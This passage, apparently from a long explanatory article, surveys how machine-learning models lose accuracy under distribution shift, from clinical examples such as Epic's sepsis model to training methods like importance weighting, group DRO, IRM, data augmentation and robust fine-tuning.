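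The best-known disappointment is Epic's model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital records software, sold the model to score each patient's risk, and hundreds of hospitals used it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. External validation means testing a model on data from a place that played no part in building it. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the AUROC at Michigan was 0.63. Different definitions of sepsis may explain part of the gap. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

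Newer reviews find smaller losses. *AI Models Fail External Hypothermia Validation* (Yesil, 2026) describes one in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research* that pooled 28 studies, with 60,796 patients, of models that predict which patients will become dangerously cold during surgery. The average C-index, a close relative of AUROC, was 0.84 on the training patients, 0.84 on held-out patients from the same source and 0.76 on patients from elsewhere. Yesil, a physician who writes about medical AI, blames "local overfitting". However, performance fell only when the source changed, so these figures are not evidence that the models had simply memorised their training patients. The comparison is rough, because the studies that tested a model elsewhere are not the same set as those that did not.

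In a review of 39 studies on using AI to tell two kinds of brain tumour apart in scans, sensitivity fell from 88.9% to 83.8% at new centres and specificity fell from 83.0% to 80.7%, according to Yesil's *AI Models Miss Brain Metastases Too Often* (2026).

Performance can fall further when a system is used farther from where it was developed. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) describes a model for judging risk in pregnancy that had an AUROC of 0.964 on its developers' data and 0.865 on 382 records from three Nigerian hospitals. Its calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed rates, worsened far more, with the average gap growing from about 4.5 percentage points to 23. The decline would therefore have been moderate for a clinic that used the scores only to rank patients, but severe for one that acted on the predicted risks. Among the third of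 women with the highest blood sugar, the AUROC was 0.581, although this figure is based on so few records that its margin of error runs from 0.43 to 0.73. Performance in Nigeria also depended on the training data, with an AUROC of 0.920 for models trained on one public source and 0.816 for those trained on another.

Some models lose little performance on new data. Friedman, Parchure and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Multimodal Model for Delirium Risk Stratification*, presented a model that predicts delirium, a state of acute confusion, from hospital records and the text of clinical notes. According to OR Manager's *Study* (2025), they trained it on admissions to Mount Sinai Hospital in New York from 2016 to 2020 and tested it in live use there from March 2023. A follow-up study ran it without retraining at a second hospital, Mount Sinai Morningside. The AUROC was 0.91 there against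 0.94 at the first hospital, as Yesil reports in *AI Delirium Model Survives External Hospital Testing* (2026), although the patients were older and differed in their diagnoses and rates of dementia.

Both hospitals belong to the same health system, so the change in data was smaller than most. Even with an AUROC of 0.91, the model still gave nurses many false alarms. About three in four of the patients it flagged at the second hospital did not have delirium. At the first hospital the figure was four in five, so the model did better by this measure at the second hospital, even though its AUROC was lower there. A higher rate of delirium among the older patients would produce this effect.

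*Prediction Models for In-Hospital Delirium Using Routinely Collected Electronic Health Record Data*, a systematic review of 29 studies, found that more complex algorithms did not consistently transfer to new data better than simple ones. Only a minority of the studies followed patients forward in time or tried the model in clinical work.

### Losses that grow with time

Data can also change over time while a model is used in the same place. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all the data up to a given date and tested them on later periods, then moved the date forward and repeated the process. One of their three datasets consists of 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors, taken between 1905 and 2013. The models had to classify each student as a boy or a girl, using clues such as hairstyles and clothing that stay useful for a decade or two.

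The most accurate models were convolutional networks, which analyze an image in small patches. Their accuracy was about 92.8% on portraits from the period covered by their training data and about 79% on later ones. The simplest type of network lost less accuracy, falling from about 69% to 62%. Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the features that make a model accurate in its own period are the first to lose their meaning. Their maps of which pixels mattered most support this, showing that the convolutional networks relied on small details around the eyes while the simplest network used the whole picture.

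The more accurate model can still be the better choice even if its accuracy falls faster. After losing 14 points, the convolutional networks were still 17 points ahead on later portraits. The accuracy curves eventually meet, but by then every model is close to guessing. The second dataset, in which models predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, has the same pattern. The models that read words in order lost the most, but their average error on later reviews was still slightly lower, at about 0.82 compared with 0.84 or more for simpler models that ignore word order. Current accuracy probably matters more than the rate of decline for a system that its owner retrains every year, but the rate matters more for one that will go unchanged for decades.

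On the third dataset, where the task is to identify a scientific paper's subject, most models lost only about 3 points of AUROC on a 100-point scale. This figure may understate the loss, because all of the text models used the output of a language model published in 2019. A classifier "trained up to 2005" drew on knowledge of how people wrote in later years, which a real system from 2005 could not have had. The study also covers only three datasets, and because its models differ in both size and type, it cannot show for certain which of the two affects the rate of decline.

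### Language models and questions they have already seen

The leak from the future is a mild case of test contamination, which makes robustness especially hard to measure in language models. The web pages in their training data include many well-known tests along with the answers. A model may have memorized an answer, in which case a lower score on new questions shows that the old score was too high, not that the model copes badly with change. Researchers had not trained the image classifiers that Recht and colleagues examined on the old test's pictures, although they had looked at scores on that test many times.

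Rewording the old questions does not show whether a model has memorised them. A drop in the score may mean that the model failed to recognise a memorised question, or that it understands the problem but is sensitive to phrasing. Even if the score holds, the model may have recognised the question in its new words.

Testing on new questions better separates the two explanations, earlier exposure to the test and lack of robustness. Suppose a model scores 92% on a public test and 88% on new questions that people find equally hard. An editor then adds an irrelevant sentence to each new question, and the score falls to 80%. The model had seen neither version of the new questions, so the 8-point drop reflects a lack of robustness to irrelevant detail. Earlier exposure is the most likely reason for the initial 4-point drop, if the new questions are well matched in difficulty to the public ones.

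For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned more than 1,000 new problems in the style of a popular school mathematics test and checked that people solved the old and new problems about equally often. Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems. Models that were more likely to reproduce the old questions word for word tended to have larger gaps, which suggests memorisation. The strongest models of the time showed hardly any gap. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) added a plausible but irrelevant clause to problems of the same kind, and accuracy fell by as much as 65%. The methods in both papers remain of interest, but the figures do not show how current models perform, because those models are far stronger than the ones available in 2024.

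A change in the mix of questions can also change a score, even without memorisation or fragility. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examined tests for language models that contain many near-duplicate questions. It found that removing questions that were too similar to others changed overall accuracy significantly on some tests, because one well-represented topic no longer dominated the average. Other tests were more stable. Anyone comparing an old test with a new one therefore has to match the topics as well as the difficulty.

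### Shortcuts

The measurements show that models lose accuracy but not why. One common cause is that models rely on shortcuts, also called spurious correlations, which are features that predict the answer in the training data but not in general.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on X-rays from two American institutions. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the images from Mount Sinai but only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. The network had an AUROC of 0.931 on held-out images from these two institutions and 0.815 on images from a third institution, in Indiana.

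The two training institutions differed so much that an image's source strongly predicted the diagnosis. Zech and colleagues calculated that a model that ignored the lungs and ranked every Mount Sinai image above every image from the other institution would have reached an AUC of 0.861. A network could identify the source of an image more than 99.9% of the time. Small marks can be enough for this, such as the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Knowing the source didn't help in Indiana, where all the images came from one place. A developer who merged the two datasets to make the model more general would have enabled it to use the source as a shortcut.

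Models tend to learn shortcuts because training reinforces any feature that reduces errors on the training examples. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) demonstrates this with an artificial task in which shape determines the answer and colour only tends to match it. A model that used only shape was about 85% accurate in all conditions. When colour matched the answer in 98% of training examples, an ordinary model learned to rely on colour and reached almost 99% accuracy in training. Reversing the colours, so that they matched the answer only 2% of the time, reduced that model's accuracy to 14%. Natural shifts are rarely this severe. More often, the shortcut stops predicting the answer rather than predicting the wrong one, so the model loses the accuracy it gained from the shortcut but does not do much worse than chance.

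The same trade-off appears with more realistic images. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (2025) trained a model to find trucks and buses in images where vehicle type and colour were correlated. Strengthening the correlation from 75% to 90% raised accuracy for trucks by 4.2% on a test with the same bias and lowered it by 21% on a test without it. A developer who ran only the first test would have recorded an improvement. A model can therefore score better on old data and worse on new data, as happened for most of the X-rays in the work of Salaudeen and colleagues.

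Training data usually contains examples that contradict a shortcut, but too few to change what the model learns. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset for this problem, most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) reports an accuracy of 57.3% on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. Kumar argues that the network classifies the typical pictures by one shared rule and fits each exception separately. As evidence, the paper reports that a small fixed disturbance of the training pictures changes the model's answer far more often for the exceptions than for the rest. A network can therefore classify nearly every training picture correctly, including the exceptions, and still fail on new pictures of water birds on land.

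*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists several kinds of shortcuts: textures and backgrounds in images, rare words in text, clinical rules of thumb in medical records, and a person's sex or race. Age can also be a shortcut. In *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Jarvis (2026) gives the example of a model that predicts pneumonia only for older people because most of the pneumonia cases in its training data were in older people.

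Models that answer questions about pictures also take shortcuts, though it is difficult to say how often. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) built a set of such questions from the mistakes of one model, GPT-4o, keeping those that a shortcut seemed to explain. The paper acknowledges that this may favour the kinds of shortcut found in that model's training data. A low score on this test confirms that a weakness exists, but cannot show how common such failures are, because the test was built from failures.

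Errors caused by a shortcut are hard to detect because the model remains confident in its wrong answer. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) points out that many methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs fail for this reason. Methods that estimate accuracy on new data without labels have the same problem. *ODP-Bench* (2025), a comparison of such methods, found that they failed on datasets where a strong shortcut linked groups to answers. When the researchers tested one category at a time, which removed the shortcut, the methods again ranked models in roughly the right order.

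### Underspecification

Sometimes the training data give a model no reason to prefer the right feature over the wrong one. If every truck in a training set is white and every bus is red, a model that classifies by colour and a model that classifies by shape will both label every picture correctly, including those in a held-out test set from the same source. They will disagree on a red truck, which the colour model will label a bus.

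In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use the term "underspecification" for cases where training can produce many models that score equally well on a test but perform differently on new data. The training data and test score don't determine which of these models the developer gets, so the result depends on accidents such as the random numbers from which training starts. They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only those starting numbers. The copies scored almost identically on the ordinary test but differed much more on blurred or otherwise altered pictures. Models that grade photographs of the retina showed a similar pattern on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data.

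Other kinds of system also have this problem. *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024) describes 16 software agents that learned by trial and error to control how fast a computer sends data over a network. All 16 had the same training set-up and did well in familiar conditions, but 5 did not do well in new conditions. The tumour classifiers of Miller and colleagues, which all initially scored 95% but ranged from 50% to 95% at the new hospital, look like a larger example of the same problem, though those models also differed in design.

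A model that relies on a shortcut scores higher on the old test, so selecting models by that score favors the wrong one. In a case of underspecification, the models score about the same, so the old test can't be used to choose between them. If a supplier retrains a classifier on the same data and confirms that its test score is unchanged, the new version may still behave differently at a hospital where the old one worked well, so an external validation of one version is weak evidence about the next.

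### When the data were never there

Some losses occur simply because the training data lacked information the model needed, as with the 2019 classifier and COVID-19. A better training method would not have fixed this.

The mixed training that Koh and colleagues used on the wheat fields helps show whether the old data could have supported a good model. If a model trained on some of the new data still does badly, the new cases are probably harder for any model, or the inputs lack the necessary information. If it does well, the task is feasible and the old model was missing something.

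To test whether a lack of relevant data caused the performance loss, a developer can look for any model that learned from the old data alone and does well in the new setting. Examples include the model that used only shape in the colour experiment, 11 of the 16 network agents, and the tumour classifiers that kept 95% at the new hospital. Each shows that the old data were sufficient and that training made poor use of them in the models that did badly. If the developer suspects a shortcut, they can remove the feature, for instance by cropping the corners of every X-ray, then retrain and see whether accuracy at the new hospital rises. Failing to find a good model is weaker evidence, since the next attempt might have produced one, but after many varied attempts a lack of relevant data becomes the most plausible explanation.

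The invented pneumonia classifier caught only 71% of the cases X-rayed on the fourth hospital's portable machine. The lack of portable images in its training set could explain this. Suppose, however, that the company retrained it 20 times on the original images, and one version caught 88% of the portable cases. The original images would then have been enough to train a better version, but the company couldn't identify it using its own test if all 20 versions scored 90%.

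## Can training make a model robust to data it has not seen?

Training can make a model more robust to a change if the developer knows something about the change in advance or the training data contain something like it. The hypothetical company that retrained its pneumonia classifier 20 times had neither advantage. Training methods differ mainly in what the developer must know, such as how common night-time photographs will be or which features will still predict the answer.

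### Weighting the old examples

Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled photographs for training a model to recognise pedestrians, 900 taken by day and 100 by night, but half of the photographs in use will be from the night. Ordinary training minimises the average error over the 1,000 examples, so daytime photographs get nine-tenths of the weight. Importance weighting instead multiplies the error on each example by

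w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how often such an input occurs in the new setting, divided by how often it occurred in the old one. Each day photograph gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each night photograph gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Day and night then each make up half of the total. If the shift is a pure covariate shift, the weighted error on old examples is an unbiased estimate of the error in the new setting.

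The developer can estimate the ratio without new labels, given enough new inputs. One way is to train a second classifier to tell new inputs from old ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives a photograph a probability c of being new, the estimated ratio is c/(1 − c). For a night photograph, c should be 5/6, which gives a weight of 5.

The cost is a less precise estimate, because a few examples now carry much of the weight. Maia Polo and Vicente (2020), in *Effective Sample Size, Dimensionality, and Generalization in Covariate Shift Adaptation*, analyse this cost through the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative:

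n_eff = (Σw)² / Σw²

The weights in the example add up to 1,000 and their squares add up to about 2,778, so the effective sample size is 360. Maia Polo and Vicente also prove that, with ideal weights, adding features to each input never raises the effective sample size of a large sample and can lower it. They recommend reducing the number of features before weighting.

Developers can also cap the largest weights, which is called clipping. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) links clipping to the effective sample size. Capping the weights at 2 in the example would double that size to about 720, but night photographs would make up 29% of the weighted data instead of half. Much of the theory assumes easier conditions than developers face in practice. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026)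 points out that much existing work assumes either that the ratio has an upper limit or that the developer knows it exactly.

Weighting fails when the old data contain nothing like the new inputs. If the camera will also be used in fog and none of the 1,000 photographs shows any, p_old is zero for foggy scenes, and the developer has no foggy photographs to weight more heavily. The portable X-rays at the fourth hospital present the same problem. Weights also make little difference to a network large enough to fit every training example perfectly, because a perfect fit minimises the weighted error whatever the weights are.

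### Correcting for label shift

Under label shift, the developer has to reweight answers instead of inputs. Assuming label shift, the prevalence of the illness at the second clinic in the earlier example could be calculated from the share of positive results (11.6%). *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) extends this calculation to any classifier and any number of answers.

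On labelled old data, the developer records how often each prediction occurs together with each correct answer. This table is the confusion matrix, C. The developer then counts how often the classifier makes each prediction on the new inputs, μ, and solves Cw = μ for the weights w. For the two clinics the equations are

0.18 w_ill + 0.08 w_healthy = 0.116

0.02 w_ill + 0.72 w_healthy = 0.884

and the solution is w_ill = 0.1 and w_healthy = 1.225. Illness is a tenth as common as before, so its share falls from 20% to 2%. The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, as long as the equations have a single solution. With two answers, this means only that it flags ill and healthy patients at different rates.

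A clinic can apply the correction without retraining. The rule in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) is to multiply each score's odds by the new odds of illness and divide by the old ones. A patient with a 60% risk at the first clinic has odds of 1.5. Multiplying by the new odds of 2/98 and dividing by the old odds of 20/80 gives odds of about 0.12, or a risk of about 11%.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this approach with an older one that uses the scores themselves. The developer guesses each answer's new share, adjusts every score to fit the guess, averages the adjusted scores to get a better guess, and repeats until the shares stop changing. This method treats the scores as true probabilities, so it depends on good calibration.

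Neither approach helps if the set of classes has changed. *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026) examined a case in which the new site's labelling standard could not record one of the classes. The estimation and detection procedures it tested did not reveal the problem, and the paper concludes that the correction has to come from the documentation of the patient group.

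### Training for the worst group

Unlike importance weighting, which requires the new proportions, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) requires only a list of groups and a record of which group each training example belongs to. It minimises the error of the worst-performing group, in practice by repeatedly raising the weight of groups with large errors.

Two invented pedestrian models show the trade.

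| | Error by day | Error by night | Overall, 10% night | Overall, 50% night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4% | 30% | 6.6% | 17% |
| Group DRO | 8% | 12% | 8.4% | 10% |

The second model is worse on data like the training set, but its error cannot exceed 12% for any mixture of the two groups. This protects against subpopulation shift, as long as the photographs within each group stay the same. It does not protect against fog, or against a shift between groups that were not recorded, such as wet and dry roads. Group DRO can also give too much weight to a group that is hard only because its labels are unreliable. Like importance weighting, it has little effect on a network that has already fitted every training example, unless the developer limits the fit, for example by stopping training early.

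### Training for features that stay predictive

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is meant to keep a model from relying on shortcuts by comparing several training environments, such as different hospitals. The network turns each input into features, and a linear classifier turns those features into an answer. Training searches for features for which the same linear classifier is the best in every environment.

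Colored MNIST, a test made of tinted handwritten digits, illustrates the reasoning behind IRM. The tint matches the label for 90% of the digits in one environment and 80% in another, while the shape predicts the label with 75% accuracy in both. As in the earlier experiment with shape and colour, ordinary training favours the shortcut, which here is tint. But the best way to use tint differs between the environments, since a red digit has a 90% chance of one label in the first and 80% in the second. The relationship between shape and label is the same in both, so IRM should use shape and ignore tint. The model could then remain accurate in a third environment, where the tint matches the label only 10% of the time.

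IRM works only if the shortcut varies among the training environments. If the tint matched the label 90% of the time in both, IRM could not identify it as a shortcut. The same problem would arise for a company with X-rays from three hospitals that all put the same mark on images of very ill patients.

### Altering the training data

Data augmentation means adding altered copies of the training examples with the same labels. For photographs, common changes include random crops, mirror images and colour shifts. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, describe augmentation as a way of removing features. If the colours of a picture change at random while its label stays the same, colour stops being a useful clue. The developer must know which changes keep the label correct, since turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9.

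*Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (Hwang, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of an image classifier, one of which was trained with augmentation and other standard regularization methods. Accuracy on artificially degraded pictures was 66.5% with these methods and 58.3% without them. The augmentations included some of the same kinds of damage, such as changes in brightness and contrast, so this test was not entirely new to the model. But accuracy on pictures converted into drawings also rose, from 44.1% to 54.9%.

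In *The Matching Principle*, Rajput (2026) asks which input changes a model should be trained to withstand, and proposes adding a penalty to the training error that grows when a small change in the input moves the model's internal representation of it. Rajput measures drift as the square of this movement. In a simple linear model, a penalty of strength λ on one direction of change divides the drift in that direction by (1 + 2λ)², so a strength of 1 cuts it to a ninth. If the penalty misses a direction in which real inputs will vary, the drift in that direction remains however large λ is. Rajput therefore recommends an equal penalty in every direction unless the developer knows which directions matter. Adding a little random noise to the inputs has roughly this effect.

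The proof covers only the linear case, and the results for deep networks are experiments. In one, Rajput added noise to pictures of clothing in 16 known directions. Accuracy was 39.9% with ordinary training and 75.8% with a penalty that forced the network to ignore those directions. A penalty spread evenly across directions reached 65.5%, and one aimed at the wrong directions reached 44.1%. Some form of penalty beat unpenalised training on all 15 main measures, but the form varied by task, and unpenalised training is a weak baseline. On one test of the worst shift, a rival method scored 81.7% and Rajput's scored 69.2%. Rajput also leaves out shortcuts and changes in the right answer, so the principle applies more to noise and similar disturbances than to the kind of failure that Zech and colleagues found in pneumonia X-rays.

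### Do the special methods beat careful ordinary training?

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for coping with unseen environments, each with reported improvements. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that inconsistent testing explained some of these gains. They built a common test, DomainBed, from seven image collections, each divided into environments such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. They trained on all but one environment and tested on the one left out, giving every method the same network, the same data augmentation and the same number of attempts at finding good settings. They trained 45,900 networks in total.

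Ordinary training on the pooled data averaged 67.0% accuracy, and none of the eight special methods beat it by more than 0.2 percentage points. It even beat the best published results on the four collections where the paper compares them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, strong augmentation and careful tuning.

| Method | Average over seven collections | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on training environments | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on the test environment |
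|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| Group DRO | 65.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 51.8 | 70.2 |

The last two columns explain much of the disappointment. Every method has settings, such as how strongly to enforce its special requirement. IRM clearly beat ordinary training on the tinted digits when the researchers chose its settings by accuracy on data from the test environment, which a real developer does not have. When they used held-out data from the training environments instead, they favoured settings that let the model use tint, and IRM's advantage disappeared. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method is incomplete without a way to choose its settings.

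DomainBed is also a weak test of the methods designed to remove shortcuts. In six of its seven collections, the environments differ mainly in how the pictures look, and the relation between picture and label stays the same, so these methods have little to remove.

*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that special methods often fail because their extra requirement worsens the basic fit to the training data, and proposes enforcing the requirement only among models that already fit as well as possible. *ERM++* (2023) further improved the tuning of ordinary training and found that adding earlier special methods raised accuracy by only another half a point. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) collects similar findings from other tests, along with a theoretical paper from 2021 that found no fundamental advantage in IRM. The 2025 paper suggests giving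 the model a description of the environment an input comes from, so that the same input can get different answers in different places. A hospital, for instance, could easily supply the type of X-ray machine.

The most recent large comparison supports the special methods slightly more than its own summary suggests. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), Dong, Li and colleagues trained 7,402 networks on tasks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. They describe the special methods' gains over ordinary training as marginal and stress that no method was best everywhere. One method, for example, came first in several tests of recognising actions in kitchens and last in diagnosing faults in motors. But another method, MOOSA, which gives the network extra exercises during training, such as predicting one kind of input from another, had a higher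 average accuracy than ordinary training in all ten comparisons that used several training environments. Its lead ranged from 1 point, in judging whether speakers' sentiments were positive, to 8 points, in diagnosing motor faults (78.2% against 69.9%).

Even so, networks trained directly on the new operating conditions diagnosed the motor faults with 99.9% accuracy, so the task was feasible. The best special method closed less than a third of the gap to that accuracy.

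### Large and varied training data

A developer can train a model on far more varied data instead of using a cleverer method. The best-studied example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images and can sort pictures into categories using only the categories' names. It lost much less accuracy than earlier classifiers did on drawings, sketches and other unusual pictures. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible reasons for this, including the amount of data and the use of captions, and found that the main one was the variety of the training images.

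Variety could help in two ways. A model that has seen many styles might learn what a dog looks like in any style, including new ones. Or the web might contain so many sketches that a test on sketches is no longer a test on new data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) reported that a model retrained without the training images most similar to the test pictures did almost as well, which seemed to rule out the second explanation.

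Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, found a flaw in that argument. Removing near-copies of the test sketches had left at least 11 million other drawings, paintings and graphics in the training set. They built a set of 57 million images, almost all photographs, and trained CLIP on it. This model scored 17.8% on drawings and other renditions, against 39.6% for a model trained on an ordinary web sample of the same size. The model trained on photographs was slightly better on photographs. The scores are low because these models are small, but the ratio between the two models' scores barely changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images.

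*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) compared models trained on different mixes of image styles, keeping the size of the training set about the same. A model trained almost entirely on photographs recognised 19.5% of a set of sketches. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. Including sketches of the same objects as in the test raised it to 44.3%. Adding the other styles without sketches therefore achieved a little over two-fifths of the improvement seen when sketches were included.

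Adding data of the new kind can also lower accuracy if the data is poorly chosen. When Kempf and colleagues added sketches of some objects to the varied training set and tested the model on sketches of other objects, accuracy fell from 30.1% to 28.1%. They suspected that the model had learned to treat any sketch as one of the objects it had seen sketched. Adding sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers avoided this problem and raised accuracy to 36.9%. If the invented company added portable X-rays only of patients with pneumonia, its classifier could similarly learn to treat any portable X-ray as a sign of pneumonia.

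### What pretraining can and cannot fix

Most developers start with a large model that has already been trained on a broad collection of data (pretraining) and train it further on examples of their own task (fine-tuning). Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* that pretraining helps with new kinds of input but not with biased training data.

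The reasoning starts from a simple linear model. Suppose every photograph used for fine-tuning was taken by day, so that the feature for darkness is always zero. Fine-tuning then leaves the weight on darkness unchanged, and the model processes night photographs using the weight from pretraining, which may be a good one. For features that vary in the fine-tuning data, the model ends up with the same weights wherever it started. If those data contain a shortcut, the pretrained model learns it just as a model trained from scratch would.

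Experiments with large networks were consistent with this. Pretrained models did better than expected on upside-down pictures and unfamiliar tints, but not when a tint had been a shortcut in the fine-tuning data. On Recht and colleagues' re-creation of ImageNet, which contains no new kinds of picture, none of 55 pretrained models exceeded the accuracy predicted by the usual relation between old and new accuracy by more than 1.8 points. A pretrained model may also need few examples if they are well chosen. Fine-tuning on 64 pictures selected so that a shortcut no longer predicted hair colour gave a more robust classifier of hair colour than fine-tuning on the whole, biased collection.

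Model size by itself seems to matter less. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which tests models on pictures that change gradually, found that larger models lost less accuracy, but that their higher accuracy on ordinary pictures accounted for the difference.

Recent results for specialised models are mixed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that pretraining on satellite images gave no advantage in accuracy over general pretraining when the images were degraded. The satellite models were also more overconfident in all 15 combinations of type and severity of damage. The paper cites a separate benchmark in which the performance of both kinds of model fell by roughly 15% to 20% in new places, with new sensors and at later times. For models pretrained on tables of data, *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that every model performed worse on shifted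 data, though often only slightly. The group with the largest average loss, models pretrained on real rather than synthetic tables, lost about 0.02 of AUROC.

Test contamination can hide a language model's drop in performance on new data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that a model can also look robust because a benchmark resembles its pretraining data, yet fail when users' goals or the form of the interaction change.

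### Losing robustness in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning often removes some of the robustness a model gained in pretraining. *Efficient and Versatile Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-shot Models* (2024) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet raised its accuracy on that dataset from 63.4% to 75.9% but lowered its average accuracy on five shifted test sets from 48.7% to 44.2%.

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) explains how fine-tuning can make a model worse on data unlike the fine-tuning examples. Fine-tuning usually adjusts the whole network, including a new final layer that starts with random weights. At first, this layer causes large errors, and training changes the pretrained features to compensate. These changes suit the fine-tuning examples, but the features for other kinds of input do not change in the same way, so the final layer no longer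 fits them. The paper proposes training the final layer alone first, then the whole network. *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (2021) instead proposes averaging the network's weights from before and after fine-tuning.

Hwang and colleagues found that fine-tuning can reduce robustness most in the models that were most accurate beforehand. They fine-tuned models on one small set of unusual pictures at a time and tested them on other sets. Before fine-tuning, a CLIP model pretrained on two billion web images had the highest accuracy on most of the sets. Afterwards, it was less accurate on the other sets than models pretrained on much smaller collections. A model pretrained only on ImageNet gained 1.3 points on average, and 3.9 with the best remedy, a version of weight averaging. For the two-billion-image model, training only the final layer worked best. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*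 (2025) confirms that existing remedies do not always keep the original model's robustness.

Fine-tuning can also increase robustness if it is designed to. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned models that analyse tissue slides. One model initially had similar internal representations for slides from the same medical centre, whether or not they contained cancer. After fine-tuning, its representations grouped the slides by biology instead. Of the 10 most robust models in the comparison, 8 were fine-tuned, and fine-tuning also moved every model up the ranking for ordinary performance.

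### Adapting after deployment

Once a system is in use, its owner can collect the data that the developer lacked. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would start by labelling a small set of cartoons. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found support for this in experiments with CLIP, where a few drawings raised accuracy on drawings more than a far larger number of extra photographs did. Models trained on more photographs also needed fewer drawings to reach a given accuracy. A few hundred labelled portable X-rays, from both healthy and ill patients, would probably help the fourth hospital more than any change of method.

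Retraining has its own risks. The new sample may be unrepresentative, the model's past predictions may have distorted the labels, as in the intensive care example, and the model may get worse at cases it used to handle. Mixing old examples with the new ones reduces this last risk, and testing the new version on both old and new data before it replaces the old version helps to detect any decline.

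Labelling takes time, but test-time adaptation adjusts the model using only the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. One common technique updates the averages that a network uses to standardise its internal signals. If a new X-ray machine makes every image brighter, subtracting the new average brightness removes the difference. But pneumonia also makes parts of the lung look whiter, so if an outbreak fills a day's queue with pneumonia cases, the same subtraction removes some of the evidence the classifier needs. The images alone may not show whether the machine or the mix of patients has changed.

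Another technique adjusts the network so that its predictions on new inputs become more confident. This helps if most of the predictions are already right, but it strengthens the error if a shortcut has made them wrong. The impossibility results of Ben-David and colleagues also apply to this technique.

A system that keeps changing is also harder to vouch for, because the version in use is no longer the one the hospital tested. An owner can limit this risk by keeping a fixed copy to return to and by regularly testing the system on a small labelled sample. *From Approximation to Emergence* compares the task to monitoring a moving system instead of certifying a fixed one.

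### Does robustness require a causal model?

All of these methods aim at a limited set of changes. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system able to cope with a very large set of changes must have learned a causal model of its surroundings, which specifies what causes what and with what probabilities.

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision, such as whether to treat a patient, and receives a pay-off that depends on the decision and the state of the world. The shifts are interventions, which change one or more variables in the world, and random mixtures of interventions. A drug that cures a disease is an intervention, and a drug that works for 30% of patients is a mixture. The agent is told what has changed in each shift but cannot retrain. Its regret is the difference between the best achievable average pay-off and its own. If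 its regret is zero for every shift, an observer can use the agent's decisions alone to reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the pay-off.

Suppose, as a simple case, that treatment is worth +1 for an ill patient and −1 for a healthy one, and doing nothing is worth 0. Without information about individual patients, the best policy is to treat whenever more than half of them are ill. The observer tells the agent that a random share q of patients will be made ill and the rest left as they were. If a share p was ill before this shift, the share afterwards is q + (1 − q)p. If the agent starts to treat when q passes 0.375, then 0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5, which gives p = 0.2. The observer can therefore infer from the agent's choices that 20% of patients were ill before the shift.

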